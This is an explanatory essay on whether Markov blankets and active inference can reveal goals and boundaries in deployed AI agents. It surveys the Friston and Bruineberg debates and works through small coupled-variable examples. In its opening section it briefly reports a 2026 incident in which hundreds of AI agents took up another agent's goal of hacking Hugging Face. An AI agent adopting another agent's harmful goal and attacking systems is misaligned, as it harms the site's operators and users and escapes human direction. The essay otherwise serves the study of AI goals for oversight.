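# Can Markov Blankets Identify Goal-Directed Agents Among Deployed AI Systems?

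## What a Markov blanket is and why it might reveal an agent

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from its outside. Statisticians use blankets to work out which measurements they can ignore. Researchers in active inference, a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience, also use them to define things and agents. They count anything with a blanket as a thing, and any such thing that meets further conditions as an agent.

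If that account holds up, it should help with a practical problem. Companies now run AI systems that browse the web, write and execute code, and work on projects for hours without supervision. The problem is to find what would show that a running system has goals of its own, and to determine whether its boundary lies at the model, the program that calls the model, the tools, or somewhere else.

The mathematician Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses a delivery drone to show why an AI system's goals and beliefs matter. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, and a drone with a friendly goal but a bad map can still set the pizza down on a highway. Levine accepts the common view that only the operator has goals when the software is a calculator or compiler, but thinks this view is becoming less convincing for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight,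 even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, hundreds of AI agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, which no human had supplied. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to measure whether an AI system has goals and beliefs, and what they are.

There are three kinds of candidate. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A scaffolded agent is a language model in a loop of ordinary software that gives it tools and a memory and feeds back the results of its actions. A training process produces a model by repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve some score. It is a candidate because it pushes steadily in one direction. For a language model, the first stage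 of training lowers the model's average surprise at human writing, in a sense of "surprise" that active inference also uses.

### Screening off

The definition of a blanket rests on conditional independence. Two variables A and B are conditionally independent given a third, C, when somebody who already knows C learns nothing more about B by finding out A. In symbols:

p(A, B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)

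Suppose half of all nights are cold, and a heated room is cold with probability 0.8 after a cold night and 0.2 after a mild one. The heater runs whenever the room is cold or somebody has pressed an override button, which happens one time in ten whatever the weather. The heater is therefore correlated with the night's weather, running after 82% of cold nights and only 28% of mild ones. This correlation disappears once we know whether the room is cold. The heater always runs in a cold room and runs with probability 0.1 in a warm one, regardless of the night's weather, so the room's temperature "screens off" the heater from the weather.

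The Markov blanket of the room itself, meaning the variables that screen it off from everything else, consists of the night, the heater and the override button. The night is included because it influences the room, and the heater because the room influences it. Less obviously, the button is included because it carries information about the room once somebody sees the heater running, though it carries none before anybody looks at the heater. If the heater is running and nobody pressed the button, the room must be cold. If somebody did press it, the heater would be running anyway, and for an observer who knows nothing about the night, the chance of a cold room is still one half. The electricity meter is excluded because it depends only on the heater, and the month of the year is excluded because it affects the room only through the night.

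In general, when arrows in a network run from each variable to those it influences, a variable's blanket contains its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with seven numbered nodes. Node 5 has parents 2 and 3 and children 6 and 7, and node 4 is the children's other parent. Those five nodes make up node 5's blanket, and node 1 is outside it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of this kind. The idea was appealing because it limits the variables needed for a prediction, so that anyone predicting the room needs only three.

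Pearl's blankets are not unique. Add the electricity meter to the room's blanket and the result is still a blanket, just a wasteful one. (A blanket with nothing to spare has its own name, a Markov boundary.)

Pearl's networks also have no loops, and the heated room meets that condition only because the example leaves out an arrow. A real heater warms the room, so an arrow should also run from the heater back to the room, and with that loop the parents-and-children rule is no longer guaranteed to work. Active inference is part of a broader doctrine, the free energy principle, which holds that any system with a Markov blanket can be described as if its inside inferred what lies outside. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) points out that the principle originally drew its intuitions about blankets from loop-free networks. Yet almost anything a person would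 call an agent has a loop in it, because it acts and then senses the results.

### The inside and outside of a cell

The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the idea from diagrams to living things. *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) considers physical systems whose parts affect one another only over short distances, and divides their variables into four groups. Internal states are inside the blanket, external states are outside it, and sensory and active states make up the blanket itself. Sensory states are influenced by external states and influence internal states, but internal states do not act on them directly. Active states are influenced by internal states and influence external states, but external states do not act on them directly.

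Friston's example is a cell. The chemistry within the cell is internal and the surroundings are external. The cell's surface is the sensory part of the blanket, and structures such as the actin filaments, protein fibres beneath the membrane, are the active part. The surroundings affect the chemistry only through the surface, and the chemistry affects the surroundings only through the filaments. Influence therefore runs in a loop, much like the cycle of perceiving and acting.

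Not everything has a Markov blanket. Friston argues that a candle flame does not, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

With software it is tempting to fill in the four slots on sight. Incoming text is sensory, outgoing text is active, the network is internal, and the user is external. That is labelling, though, and a label does not make two variables independent. (Nor do researchers agree on whether a partition that does pass the test is a boundary in nature or a convenience of the person who drew it.)

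### Beliefs and free energy

In this literature, surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer assigned to what then happened. With natural logarithms, an event that was certain has a surprise of 0, either result of a fair coin toss has 0.69, and a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.6.

An agent never observes the world's state directly. When somebody senses a source of heat, to borrow an example from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), the feeling of warmth is the observation, x, and the temperature of the source is a hidden state, z. The agent has a model p(x, z) of how hidden states and observations go together, and a belief q(z), which is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The variational free energy of that belief, after observing x, is

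F(q, x) = E_q[ log q(z) − log p(x, z) ] = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z | x) ) − log p(x)

Here E_q is an average taken under the belief q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. In this formula it compares the agent's belief q with p(z | x), the belief that Bayes's rule would give. The last term, −log p(x), is the surprise of the observation. Because the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise, which is why it is usually described as an upper bound on surprise.

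For example, a source might be equally likely to be hot or cool, and produce a feeling of warmth with probability 0.9 if hot and 0.3 if cool. The overall probability of feeling warmth is then 0.6, so if the agent feels it, the surprise is 0.51. If the agent still believes that hot and cool are equally likely, its free energy is 0.65. If it updates to the Bayesian answer, a 75% chance that the source is hot, its free energy falls to 0.51, and no further change of belief can lower it.

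Applying Bayes's rule directly requires p(x), a sum over every possible hidden state, which nobody can compute in a large world. The first expression for F doesn't use p(x), so a reasoner with limited computing power can search a restricted family of simple beliefs for the one with the lowest free energy. Gershman (2019) concludes in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* that without this restriction, minimising free energy is Bayesian inference, and no experiment on a passive observer could tell the two apart.

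An agent that can act can also change x. Kirchhoff and colleagues count changes to internal states as perception, which closes the gap between belief and the Bayesian answer. They count changes to active states as action, which alters the surprise itself.

### Goals as distributions

An old objection is that if agents act to reduce surprise, they should all find the most predictable place available, a dark and quiet room, and stay there.

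Part of the usual answer is that the agent measures surprise against a goal distribution, g, rather than its own forecast. This distribution assigns high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. In Levine's example, a creature's goal distribution puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C. Cold is then surprising relative to g, even if the creature confidently predicted it, so the creature puts on a coat.

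The rest of the answer is that agents also value information. Both parts appear in the expected free energy, the score by which an agent compares policies (rules for choosing actions), where lower is better:

G(π) = Σₜ E_π[ −log g(xₜ) ] − Σₜ I_π(zₜ; xₜ)

The first sum adds up, over time steps, the surprise the agent expects under policy π, measured against the goal. The second adds up the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects each observation to change its belief about the hidden state.

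Suppose g gives probability 0.98 to a temperature near 37°C and 0.02 to anything colder. The creature expects to stay warm with probability 0.95 if it wears a coat and 0.4 if it doesn't. Its expected surprise over a single time step is 0.21 nats with the coat and 2.36 without, so it chooses the coat. Curiosity could not reverse that choice, because an observation with two possible values carries at most 0.69 nats of information, which is less than the difference in expected surprise.

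Economists describe an agent differently. They give it a utility function, which attaches a number to each outcome, and assume that it picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The two descriptions are closer than they look. Define the utility of a whole course of events as

u = Σₜ log g(xₜ)

Then the goal term in the expected free energy is exactly −E_π[u], and making it as small as possible means making expected utility as large as possible. The translation also works backwards. Take any bounded utility u(x) over a finite set of observations and set g(x) = exp(u(x)) / Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Then log g(x) = u(x) − log Z. The constant shifts every policy's score equally and leaves their ranking alone. (Nothing hangs on the constant in either theory. *Active inference* (2019), a comparison with reinforcement learning, notes that an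 agent's log-preferences have no fixed zero point.)

The match is imperfect. Doubling every utility doesn't change an agent's choices in standard utility theory, but doubling log g in the expected free energy gives the goal twice as much weight relative to information, which makes the agent less curious. An agent's behaviour therefore depends on how concentrated g is. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) examines this in a maze by comparing agents with "hard" goals, which put most of the probability on the final destination, and agents with "soft" goals, which spread it out.

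These goals are also limited to what the agent observes, because g covers observations. A coding agent with such a goal could aim to see its tests pass, but it could aim for a correct program only insofar as correctness shows up in something it observes.

More basically, Gershman asks why utility should have anything to do with probability. Someone born into poverty may think it highly probable that they will lack basic goods, yet not want this. Friston and his collaborators answer that organisms evolved to treat bad states as improbable, because ancestors who spent a lot of time in them left fewer descendants. Gershman leaves open whether that is reasonable, and observes that if theorists may choose the probabilities to fit the utilities, the scheme is a "notational variant of Bayesian decision theory".

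That seems right, and it matters for AI. A goal distribution is a way of writing a goal down. Finding one in a system that somebody else built is a different job, and the evolutionary argument does not help with it, since a neural network has no ancestors. (Maybe training plays the part of natural selection. Somebody would have to show that.)

Engineers do write goals down. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) apply these formulas to AI agents that must choose between asking the user a question, calling a tool and getting on with the task. Their benchmark is a version of Twenty Questions with 25 to 300 candidate items and answers that are always accurate. A yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates evenly provides one bit of information. When the goal distribution is flat, every answer is equally welcome, so the goal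 term is the same for all questions and only information gain remains. If each question carries a penalty, the agent should ask when the expected information is worth more than the penalty. This rule is based only on the next question, so Dutta and colleagues also compute the best possible strategy to see how much worse the rule performs. They offer this approach as a design principle, and it seems sensible. But the flat goal distribution contains no preference, and the aim of identifying the hidden item came from the people who set up the game.

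### From a boundary to a purpose

Dutta and colleagues start with a task and design an agent for it. The more striking claim goes the other way, and derives something like an agent from the mere existence of a blanket. In 2013 Friston argued that any system with a blanket, provided its long-run statistics settle down, will appear to maintain its own structure. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, give a later version of the argument, which works with whole histories instead of momentary states. Compressed, it is a chain:

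1. A blanket marks a thing. Given the history of the blanket, the history of the inside is independent of the history of the outside.
2. The thing looks as if it infers. Each blanket history comes with a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over external histories, so one can read the internal history as encoding a belief about the outside.
3. Some such things look as if they act for goals. If a thing has active states, and random noise in its own states is negligible, then its most likely actions are those with the lowest expected free energy.

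The strongest candidates for agency in this scheme are "strange particles", which are things whose actions affect their internal states only through their senses. One can therefore describe them as inferring their own actions.

Each link can fail even if the others hold. A system with many feedback loops may have no Markov blanket where its wiring diagram suggests one. It may also have several, in which case there is no single answer to where the agent ends.

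A blanket alone is not enough to treat a thing as making inferences. Different blanket histories must also lead to different internal histories, because if two of them imply different things about the outside but leave the inside in the same condition, the inside cannot encode the difference. Even where this mapping exists, Friston and colleagues say only that the thing "looks as if" it makes inferences, because on their view nobody can measure what goes on behind a blanket. With an AI system, however, a developer can read every number in the running network, so it might be possible to check whether anything in there tracks the outside world, though reading the numbers is far from understanding them. Tracking may not be enough for belief, either. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which is about living organisms, argues that a blanket does not by itself produce symbols or anything that interprets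 them.

The step from inference to goals looks like the weakest. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that one can think of any system with a Markov blanket as a rudimentary agent that optimises the evidence for its own existence. They concede that this includes a pair of coupled pendulums, and then propose a narrower criterion.

The problem plausibly lies in where the goal distribution comes from. For Levine's creature, g is separate from what the creature expects to happen, so it can foresee being cold and still act to prevent it. In the derivation from blankets, the "cost" of a sensory history is just its improbability for that kind of thing, so whatever a thing normally undergoes counts as what it prefers. A pendulum, for example, counts as preferring to swing because it normally swings. With the extra conditions about active states and noise, fewer things qualify, but their preferences are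 still defined by what they normally undergo.

A more demanding approach is to interfere with the system and check whether it still reaches its apparent goal. In a thought experiment, Levine wires a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Every drop in temperature then triggers more cooling, so the thermostat chills the room it was supposed to warm. A system that kept reaching its target through such rewirings would need a model of what each mechanism does.

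Even then, an observer cannot infer both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. For example, a man who leaves his umbrella at home may expect sunshine, or he may expect rain and not mind getting wet.

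## A modelling tool or a real boundary: two readings of a Markov blanket

An observer has to make assumptions before attributing any goals or beliefs to a system. To search for a Markov blanket, they must first choose which variables to measure and which of those to count as internal. It is therefore unclear whether the blanket they find belongs to the system or to their description of it.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that researchers have conflated two kinds of Markov blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a part of a statistical model that modellers use to decide which variables to ignore. This is the instrumental reading. The realist reading takes a blanket to be a boundary in the world between an organism and its surroundings, which exists whether or not anyone models it. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a "Friston blanket". They compare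 the two kinds with markings on a map, where rivers stand for things in the landscape but contour lines are only an aid to reading it. Blankets began as modelling aids, like contour lines, but people now look for them in nature.

### How a diagram became a skin

Their history of the idea starts with a network much like the heated room's. In it, a neighbour, John, phones the homeowner when he hears the burglar alarm. John also has tinnitus, which sometimes makes him phone when the alarm is silent. The Markov blanket of his phone call therefore consists of two variables, the alarm and the tinnitus, and neither is a physical boundary like his skin.

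Blankets of this kind reduce the computation needed for approximate inference. A common shortcut updates the belief about each hidden variable using only the average effect of the others, and the blanket shows which others to include. Early papers on active inference used blankets for that purpose, and Bruineberg and colleagues do not object to this use.

On their account, the use changed around 2012 and 2013. Friston's 2013 paper, the one with the cell, also contains a simulation of a "primordial soup". Particles drift through a viscous fluid and exert short-range Newtonian and electrochemical forces on one another, though a third of them can't exert electrochemical force on the rest. At the end of the run, Friston tabulates which particles affect which electrochemically, takes the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and finds their blanket with the parents-and-children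 rule. In a coloured picture of the soup, the blanket particles surround the eight like a membrane.

It is a striking picture, but Friston made several choices on the way to it. The table leaves out the Newtonian forces. A different threshold for counting two particles as connected would give a different table. The number eight seems to have been a matter of convenience. (The membrane-like shape is no great surprise either, since the forces only work at short range and the particles sit close together.)

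The blanket is a feature of the table. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish the table from the simulated soup, and the simulated soup from any real one. They object that Friston attributes a property of the table to the soup without justifying the step. They call this a "reification fallacy", which means treating something abstract as though it were concrete.

They find the same shift from modelling tool to real boundary elsewhere, sometimes within a page or two. In a 2018 paper, Allen and Friston first write that a boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, which commits them to very little. On the next page, they write that the boundary is "known technically as a Markov blanket" and that a system that fails to conserve it dissipates into its environment. Other authors have since drawn Markov blankets around species, societies and the Earth's climate.

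### Hohwy and Clark on where a mind stops

Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark both accept the mathematics of Markov blankets but reach opposite conclusions about where the mind's boundary lies. Their disagreement suggests that the mathematics alone does not determine that boundary.

In papers from 2016 and 2017, Hohwy argues that the mind begins where the sensory receptors deliver their input and ends where the brain's predictions about movement arrive, mainly in the spinal cord. Given the states of that boundary, which is the mind's Markov blanket, information about anything beyond it, including the rest of the body, does not help predict what the mind will do. The mind therefore has to infer the world from what reaches its blanket, and a demon who supplied the same input could fool it. The mind has to infer even a notebook that its owner relies on heavily.

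Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the notebook can be inside a person's Markov blanket. Clark accepts that such blankets exist but thinks any complex creature has many of them. Each microbe in a human body has one, and so does the whole body. A spider and its web form a self-sustaining system, and a person with a trusted notebook could be another. Which boundary matters depends on what someone is trying to explain, and no blanket is "privileged in and of itself".

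Clark's best example is a 2010 experiment in which Havas and colleagues used Botox to stiffen people's faces and then timed them as they read emotional sentences. The Botox slowed their reading, which raises the question of whether a facial expression is part of understanding a sentence or just another input to it. Clark points out that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket doesn't help answer this. Some blankets include the face and others exclude it, and choosing the one that marks the mind requires already knowing whether the face is part of the mind.

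These boundaries also move. A caterpillar turns into a butterfly with a different body, diet and way of moving, and no single blanket lasts through the change. Clark concludes that a persisting agent is a process that keeps rebuilding its own boundaries.

Hohwy's worry about extending the mind in this way is that it multiplies agents. If the notebook lies outside one boundary and inside another, one organism has two overlapping agents centred on it. Clark replies that one agent can have different boundaries at different times. Spectacles are part of how a person gathers evidence while they are on the nose, and an object to hunt for once they go missing. That deals with the spectacles better than with the notebook, which its owner can think about and rely on at the same moment. (The memory file of a scaffolded agent is in much the same position as the notebook.)

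Hohwy and Clark disagree about which system to count as the mind, not about any calculation, and each can find a Markov blanket around the system he chooses.

### Inference with a model and inference within one

Bruineberg and colleagues trace the confusion to two research programmes. One is "inference with a model", in which somebody, such as a neuroscientist, uses a model to work out what they can't observe. In one of their examples, Parr and colleagues (2019) recorded brain activity and eye movements and compared several models that the brain might be using to direct the eyes. They preferred the model that predicted the recordings best, allowing for its complexity. The brain may in turn be using its model to work out what it is looking at. The neuroscientist's model or the brain's can contain Markov blankets, but these blankets are not the edge of the person in either case.

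In "inference within a model", a single diagram represents both the world and the system that infers it. One group of variables produces sensations, another responds to them, and the investigator asks under what conditions the response amounts to inference. The soup simulation is an example of this approach. The blanket between the two groups is supposed to be the boundary of an agent, so this programme is much more ambitious than the other and has to locate that boundary correctly.

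A Markov blanket can include objects outside the agent, such as the hammer a doctor uses to test a patient's reflexes. When the doctor taps the tendon at the patient's knee, neurons in the spinal cord fire and the leg kicks. The patient can also kick on purpose, through a command from the brain to the same neurons. In a network of these causes, if the brain's command is the internal state, the activity of the spinal neurons is its child and the hammer is that child's other parent, so the hammer is in the blanket. By Friston's rules, it counts as one of the patient's sensory states. If the spinal neurons are treated as internal instead, the hammer stays in the blanket as their parent. If somebody else kicks the patient's leg, that kick is in the blanket too, as another cause of the leg's movement. Variables enter a blanket because they help to predict something, and objects outside the patient's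 body can do that too.

A blanket also depends on how finely someone draws the network. In the heated room, the heater's blanket consists of the room's temperature, the override button and the electricity meter. If an investigator adds the voltage on the wire that switches the heater on, the blanket becomes that voltage and the meter, because the temperature and the button affect the heater only through the wire. Neither network is wrong, and the heater hasn't changed. The investigator can continue by adding even closer causes. Michael Anderson observed in 2017 that, for the brain, this leads to the chemicals at the nearest synapse or the ions at the last gate.

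The investigator also has to decide which variables are internal before looking for a blanket, which is a problem if the blanket is supposed to reveal what is inside. In an earlier draft of the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues take a network of twenty variables, label one of them "internal", and find its blanket. When they label a different variable "internal", they get a different blanket.

### The dilemma

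Anyone who wants to use Markov blankets to determine where an agent ends therefore has two options. They can keep to Pearl's concept, which statisticians understand well but only describes models. Or they can claim that blankets are boundaries in nature, but then they need further premises to connect the mathematics to the world. Bruineberg and colleagues suspect that those premises "may in the end be doing all of the interesting work themselves".

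One such premise would be that the world literally is a network made of smaller networks, a view they nickname "blanket-oriented ontology". This is an assumption about what the formalism applies to, so nobody could derive it from the formalism itself. A more modest realist could hold that one network represents the world's structure better than its rivals do, but it is difficult to show which one. Statisticians choose between networks by how well and how simply each accounts for some data, so their choice depends on the data. A realist who has an independent reason to prefer one network may no longer need the blanket.

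Some realists count blankets as real boundaries only around systems that minimise free energy, but far too many systems meet this condition. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed in 2020 that even a Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, meets it. Other researchers have treated the climate and enzyme reactions in a similar way.

The dilemma seems decisive against anyone who claims to derive real boundaries from the mathematics alone. It is a weaker objection to realists who acknowledge that they need extra premises, because applied mathematics always needs premises of this kind. A surveyor who uses Euclid's theorems, for example, has to establish separately which edges of a field are straight. Relying on such a premise is a problem only if nobody has evidence for it. Bruineberg and colleagues say that no one has yet made the independent case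 for the realist reading, which leaves open the possibility that someone could.

### The replies

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with 35 commentaries, which go off in many directions.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argues that there is only one kind of blanket. Pearl's appear in static networks and Friston's in systems that change over time, but both fit the same definition. Ramstead compares them to the number 1, which is the same number among the natural numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, as among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do.

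The analogy is a good one, but it gives the critics most of what they wanted. If a blanket's properties change with its setting, then a fact about blankets in loop-free networks may be false of systems with loops, and somebody has to check. (Aguilera and Buckley did check, for one class of systems, and report in their commentary that a physical interface usually fails to produce a blanket there.)

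Ramstead also argues that the free energy principle is physics and doesn't need a realist reading. On an instrumentalist view, every model in physics is a useful fiction. A scientist can model an organism as if it were inferring the causes of its sensations, use a blanket to mark the organism's edge within that model, and revise the model as evidence comes in. On this view, inference with a model and inference within a model are both just things scientists do with models.

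That position is coherent, and Bruineberg and colleagues had allowed for it. But they doubted that people in the field actually held it, citing a 2019 statement by Ramstead and three co-authors that their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems were "ontological". Ramstead answers that the "formal ontology" in this work is an attempt to build scientific models of boundaries, which anyone can test. That may be so, but a reader could easily miss that meaning in the 2019 sentence.

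Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see it as the two ends of a range. A biologist might start by using a blanket only as a tool, then add the processes by which a cell makes its own membrane, and keep adding detail until she is making quite specific claims about mechanisms. By then it is odd to insist that the model is only a convenience, because the extra premises have become ordinary parts of a scientific explanation. This seems right about how much scientists can come to claim with a model, but it does little to show that a system has a unique boundary, because even a very detailed model may contain several.

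Seth and colleagues also distinguish *being* a model from *having* one. To an outside observer, a Watt governor can count as a model of its surroundings, but it has no model that it uses. A brain that generates predictions and corrects them does have one. To decide whether a system has a model, they ask whether that hypothesis leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made without it. This may be the most useful suggestion in the exchange for people studying AI, because they could carry out the test.

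Danielle Williams defends a kind of realism that neither label covers. Scientific realists believe in whatever contributes to the explanations their best theories give. If a blanket's mathematical properties contribute in this way, a realist can believe in them without saying which physical parts make up the blanket, much as one can believe that a brain runs a certain algorithm before knowing which neurons run it. Williams agrees that anyone who also claims a physical boundary must explain how the model maps onto physical parts. This could be the most natural version of realism for software, since the same program can run on many different chips.

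Spector and Graham (2022) explain why the mapping is hard to find. Free energy is powerful in thermodynamics because physicists have a few large-scale variables, such as temperature, that characterise a system while its small-scale variables change more or less at random. The free energy principle, at least in the form that Bruineberg and colleagues discuss, doesn't identify variables of either kind. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) makes the harsher claim that Friston blankets wouldn't achieve what their defenders want even if everybody accepted them.

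In *The Emperor Is Naked*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) reply to the commentaries by sorting them under three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what their users are committed to, and what they can explain. They take the range of answers as a sign of how little the field agrees on its own commitments. This is fair, since Ramstead wants fewer kinds of blanket than they proposed and Williams wants more. They also say that their title accuses nobody of deceit. They are concerned about speculation that takes mathematics out of its original setting without engaging with it properly, which can be unintentional. They call this "bullshitting", a technical term borrowed from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt.

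### Two ways to look for an agent

An investigator with a running AI system in front of them would do different things on the two readings.

On the instrumental reading, an investigator starts from a purpose, such as predicting what the system will do when one of its tools stops working. The investigator picks variables that suit that purpose, perhaps from logs of messages and tool calls, and then builds at least two models. In one, something inside a blanket has beliefs and a goal distribution. Another includes neither, and might be a table of which action usually follows which input. The investigator tests them all on new data and keeps the one that predicts best, after a penalty for complexity.

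Suppose the agent model gave a probability of 0.5 to each of the next twenty actions the system took, and the table gave each of them 0.4. Over all twenty actions, the likelihood ratio is (0.5/0.4)²⁰, or about 87 to 1 in favour of the agent model. The investigator can then call the system an agent for this purpose. A colleague who only wants to predict the system's electricity bill may need to know only how much text it processes, and can leave out the agent model without disagreeing with the investigator.

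If an agent model fits the data but predicts nothing beyond what a mechanical model predicts, that would count against calling the system an agent. The Watt governor is probably an example. An engineer can describe it as inferring the engine's speed, but the ordinary mechanics of spinning weights already predicts its behaviour.

If investigators with different purposes chose different variables and levels of detail but kept finding the same boundary, with the same goals inside it, that result would threaten the instrumental reading as a whole. Something about the system would have to explain why they agreed, so it would be strange to keep saying that the boundary was relative to a purpose.

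On the realist reading, there is one fact to find. The investigator needs a privileged set of variables, and reasons for choosing it that don't depend on where the blankets will fall. They also need a rule for picking out the inside. They can then test every way of dividing up the variables, and exactly one division should meet the conditions for an agent. The same boundary should turn up again in a finer or coarser description of the system. (Some nesting is harmless. A cell and the body around it can both be things, but a realist who wants to know which one is the agent still has to choose.)

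Two incompatible divisions that both met the conditions would count against this reading. So would a boundary that moved when only the description of the system changed, as the heater's did when the wire was included. An undisputed agent with no blanket would be even stronger evidence against it.

A realist could drop the claim that there is a unique boundary and accept many real boundaries around many real agents. That position is consistent and close to Clark's picture. But a long list of overlapping agents would barely help an investigator find out whose goals to worry about.

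Software is in one respect easier for the realist than biology, because engineers can list every number in a neural network, whereas nobody has a complete list of the variables in a cell. But the same computation can also be described as a pattern of voltages or a sequence of bits, and each of these descriptions is exact at its own level. To prefer one of them, the realist needs a premise that the mathematics of blankets doesn't supply.

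Yon and Corlett suggest in their commentary that researchers could ask instead whether the creature itself draws the boundary. An animal might have a "cognitive blanket", their term for a model of which events depend on its own actions, and test that model by trying things out. To look for one, a psychologist could vary how reliably an animal's actions lead to their usual outcomes, and see whether the animal explores more when it has reason to doubt its control. The exploration would have to rise and fall with the animal's uncertainty, because random noise in behaviour can look much like exploration. A scientist may be able to draw a valid Pearl blanket around an animal that has no such model and relies on simple associations.

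The experiment should carry over to AI systems fairly directly. A developer can make a tool fail at random and see whether the system starts checking what its actions do. The developer still chooses what to measure, but whether the system represents the boundary is a fact about the system. A positive result would be evidence that the system keeps track of what it controls, but it would not be evidence about what the system is trying to achieve.

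## Three coupled variables: when an interface is not a blanket

A Markov blanket has to exist before anyone can argue about what it means. Finding one in software seems easy, because engineers usually build a program to interact with the rest of the world through a fixed interface, such as a stream of incoming and outgoing messages. If the inside and the outside can affect each other only through that interface, it seems obvious that the interface screens one off from the other. Friston's 2013 argument about cells relied on the same inference.

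The step is invalid, and a system with three variables is enough to show why: the outside s, the interface b and the inside z. Whether b is a blanket depends on which of two conditions is meant. For a steady-state blanket, s and z at any one moment must be independent given b at that moment, once the system's statistics have settled. For a path blanket, the whole history of s must be independent of the whole history of z, given the whole history of b. The path condition is sometimes harder to meet, even though it allows for far more information about b.

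### Three pools and three rooms

Picture three pools in a stream. Water drains from s into b, from b into z, and from z away downstream. Let s, b and z stand for how far each pool's level is above or below its usual value. Each level returns towards normal at rate 1, whatever leaves one pool enters the next, and random rain and evaporation disturb each pool separately:

ds = −s dt + √2 dW₁

db = (s − b) dt + √2 dW₂

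dz = (b − z) dt + √2 dW₃

The dW terms are independent random kicks, and the factor √2 makes them add variance at a rate of 2 per unit of time.

In the steady state, variances and covariances no longer change, so one can find them by setting their rates of change to zero. The covariance of s and b, for instance, changes at the rate Var(s) − 2 Cov(s, b), so it settles at half of Var(s). Working down the stream in this way gives

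Var(s) = 1, Cov(s, b) = 1/2, Cov(s, z) = 1/4, Var(b) = 3/2, Cov(b, z) = 7/8

The three levels follow a joint Gaussian distribution, for which conditional independence just means a conditional covariance of zero. Here it is

Cov(s, z | b) = Cov(s, z) − Cov(s, b) × Cov(b, z) / Var(b) = 6/24 − 7/24 = −1/24

So the middle pool is not a steady-state blanket, even though water can only get from s to z through it. To see why the sign is negative, suppose the middle pool is at its usual level and the upper pool is unusually full. The upper pool has probably been raising the middle one, so the middle one was probably lower a little while ago and sent less water to z. The present level of b does not determine its past levels, which also affect z.

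Given b, the best estimate of z falls by only 0.05 for each unit increase in s. If each variable influences the next with strength c instead of 1, the conditional covariance is −c⁴/(16 + 8c²), which is about −0.000006 at c = 0.1 but −1/3 at c = 2.

Now picture three rooms in a row, with b in the middle. Heat passes both ways through the walls, and the end rooms also lose heat to the street:

ds = (−s + b/2) dt + √2 dW₁

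db = (s/2 − b + z/2) dt + √2 dW₂

dz = (b/2 − z) dt + √2 dW₃

The same method gives Cov(s, z) = 1/2, Cov(s, b) = Cov(b, z) = 1 and Var(b) = 2. The conditional covariance of s and z given b is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, so the middle room is a steady-state blanket. This does not depend on the strength being 0.5. When every influence is equally strong in both directions and the noise is the same everywhere, the entry for two variables in the inverse covariance matrix is zero exactly when neither directly influences the other. A zero entry means the two are conditionally independent given all the other variables.

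### Whole histories

A complete record of b reverses both verdicts.

In the stream, the level of z at any time is a weighted sum of past levels of b, plus the effects of z's own noise. Somebody with the full record of b already knows the weighted sum, and the noise in z has nothing to do with s. Learning the history of s therefore adds nothing, and the middle pool is a path blanket. (The record does have to be complete. If it starts midway, whatever b carried from s to z beforehand is missing, and some of the correlation survives.)

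In the rooms, s and z both push on b. If the middle room warms up and the left-hand room turns out to have been hot, there is less reason to think the right-hand room was hot too. The override button and the cold room were rival explanations for a running heater in just this way. The mathematics shows it directly. Up to a constant, the equation for b contributes this to the log-probability of a set of histories:

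−¼ ∫ (db/dt + b − s/2 − z/2)² dt

Expanding the square produces the term −⅛ ∫ s z dt, which contains both histories. No other term cancels it, so the probability does not split into one factor for s and another for z. The resulting dependence is larger than the one in the stream. A complete record of b narrows down the sum s + z but gives no information about the difference s − z, and the conditional covariance of s and z at any moment is about −0.09.

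The interface b is not a path blanket because it is a single noisy variable that takes input from both sides. We can fix this by splitting b into a sensory variable o, influenced only by the outside, and an active variable a, influenced only by the inside, each with its own noise. Influence then runs in a ring, from s to o to z to a and back to s. The equation for o contributes a term that contains s but not z, and the equation for a contributes one that contains z but not s. Since no term mixes the histories of s and z, o and a together form a path blanket. Friston's division into external, sensory, active and internal states already includes this split.

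| System | Steady-state blanket? | Path blanket? |
|---|---|---|
| Stream: s → b → z, strength 1 | No (−1/24) | Yes |
| Rooms: s ↔ b ↔ z, strength 0.5 | Yes (0) | No (about −0.09) |
| Ring: s → o → z → a → s, strength 0.5 | Yes (0) | Yes |

The ring has a steady-state blanket because its four coupling strengths are equal. Removing the arrow from a to s makes the conditional covariance of s and z about −0.003, which breaks the steady-state blanket but not the path blanket.

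### How rare steady-state blankets are

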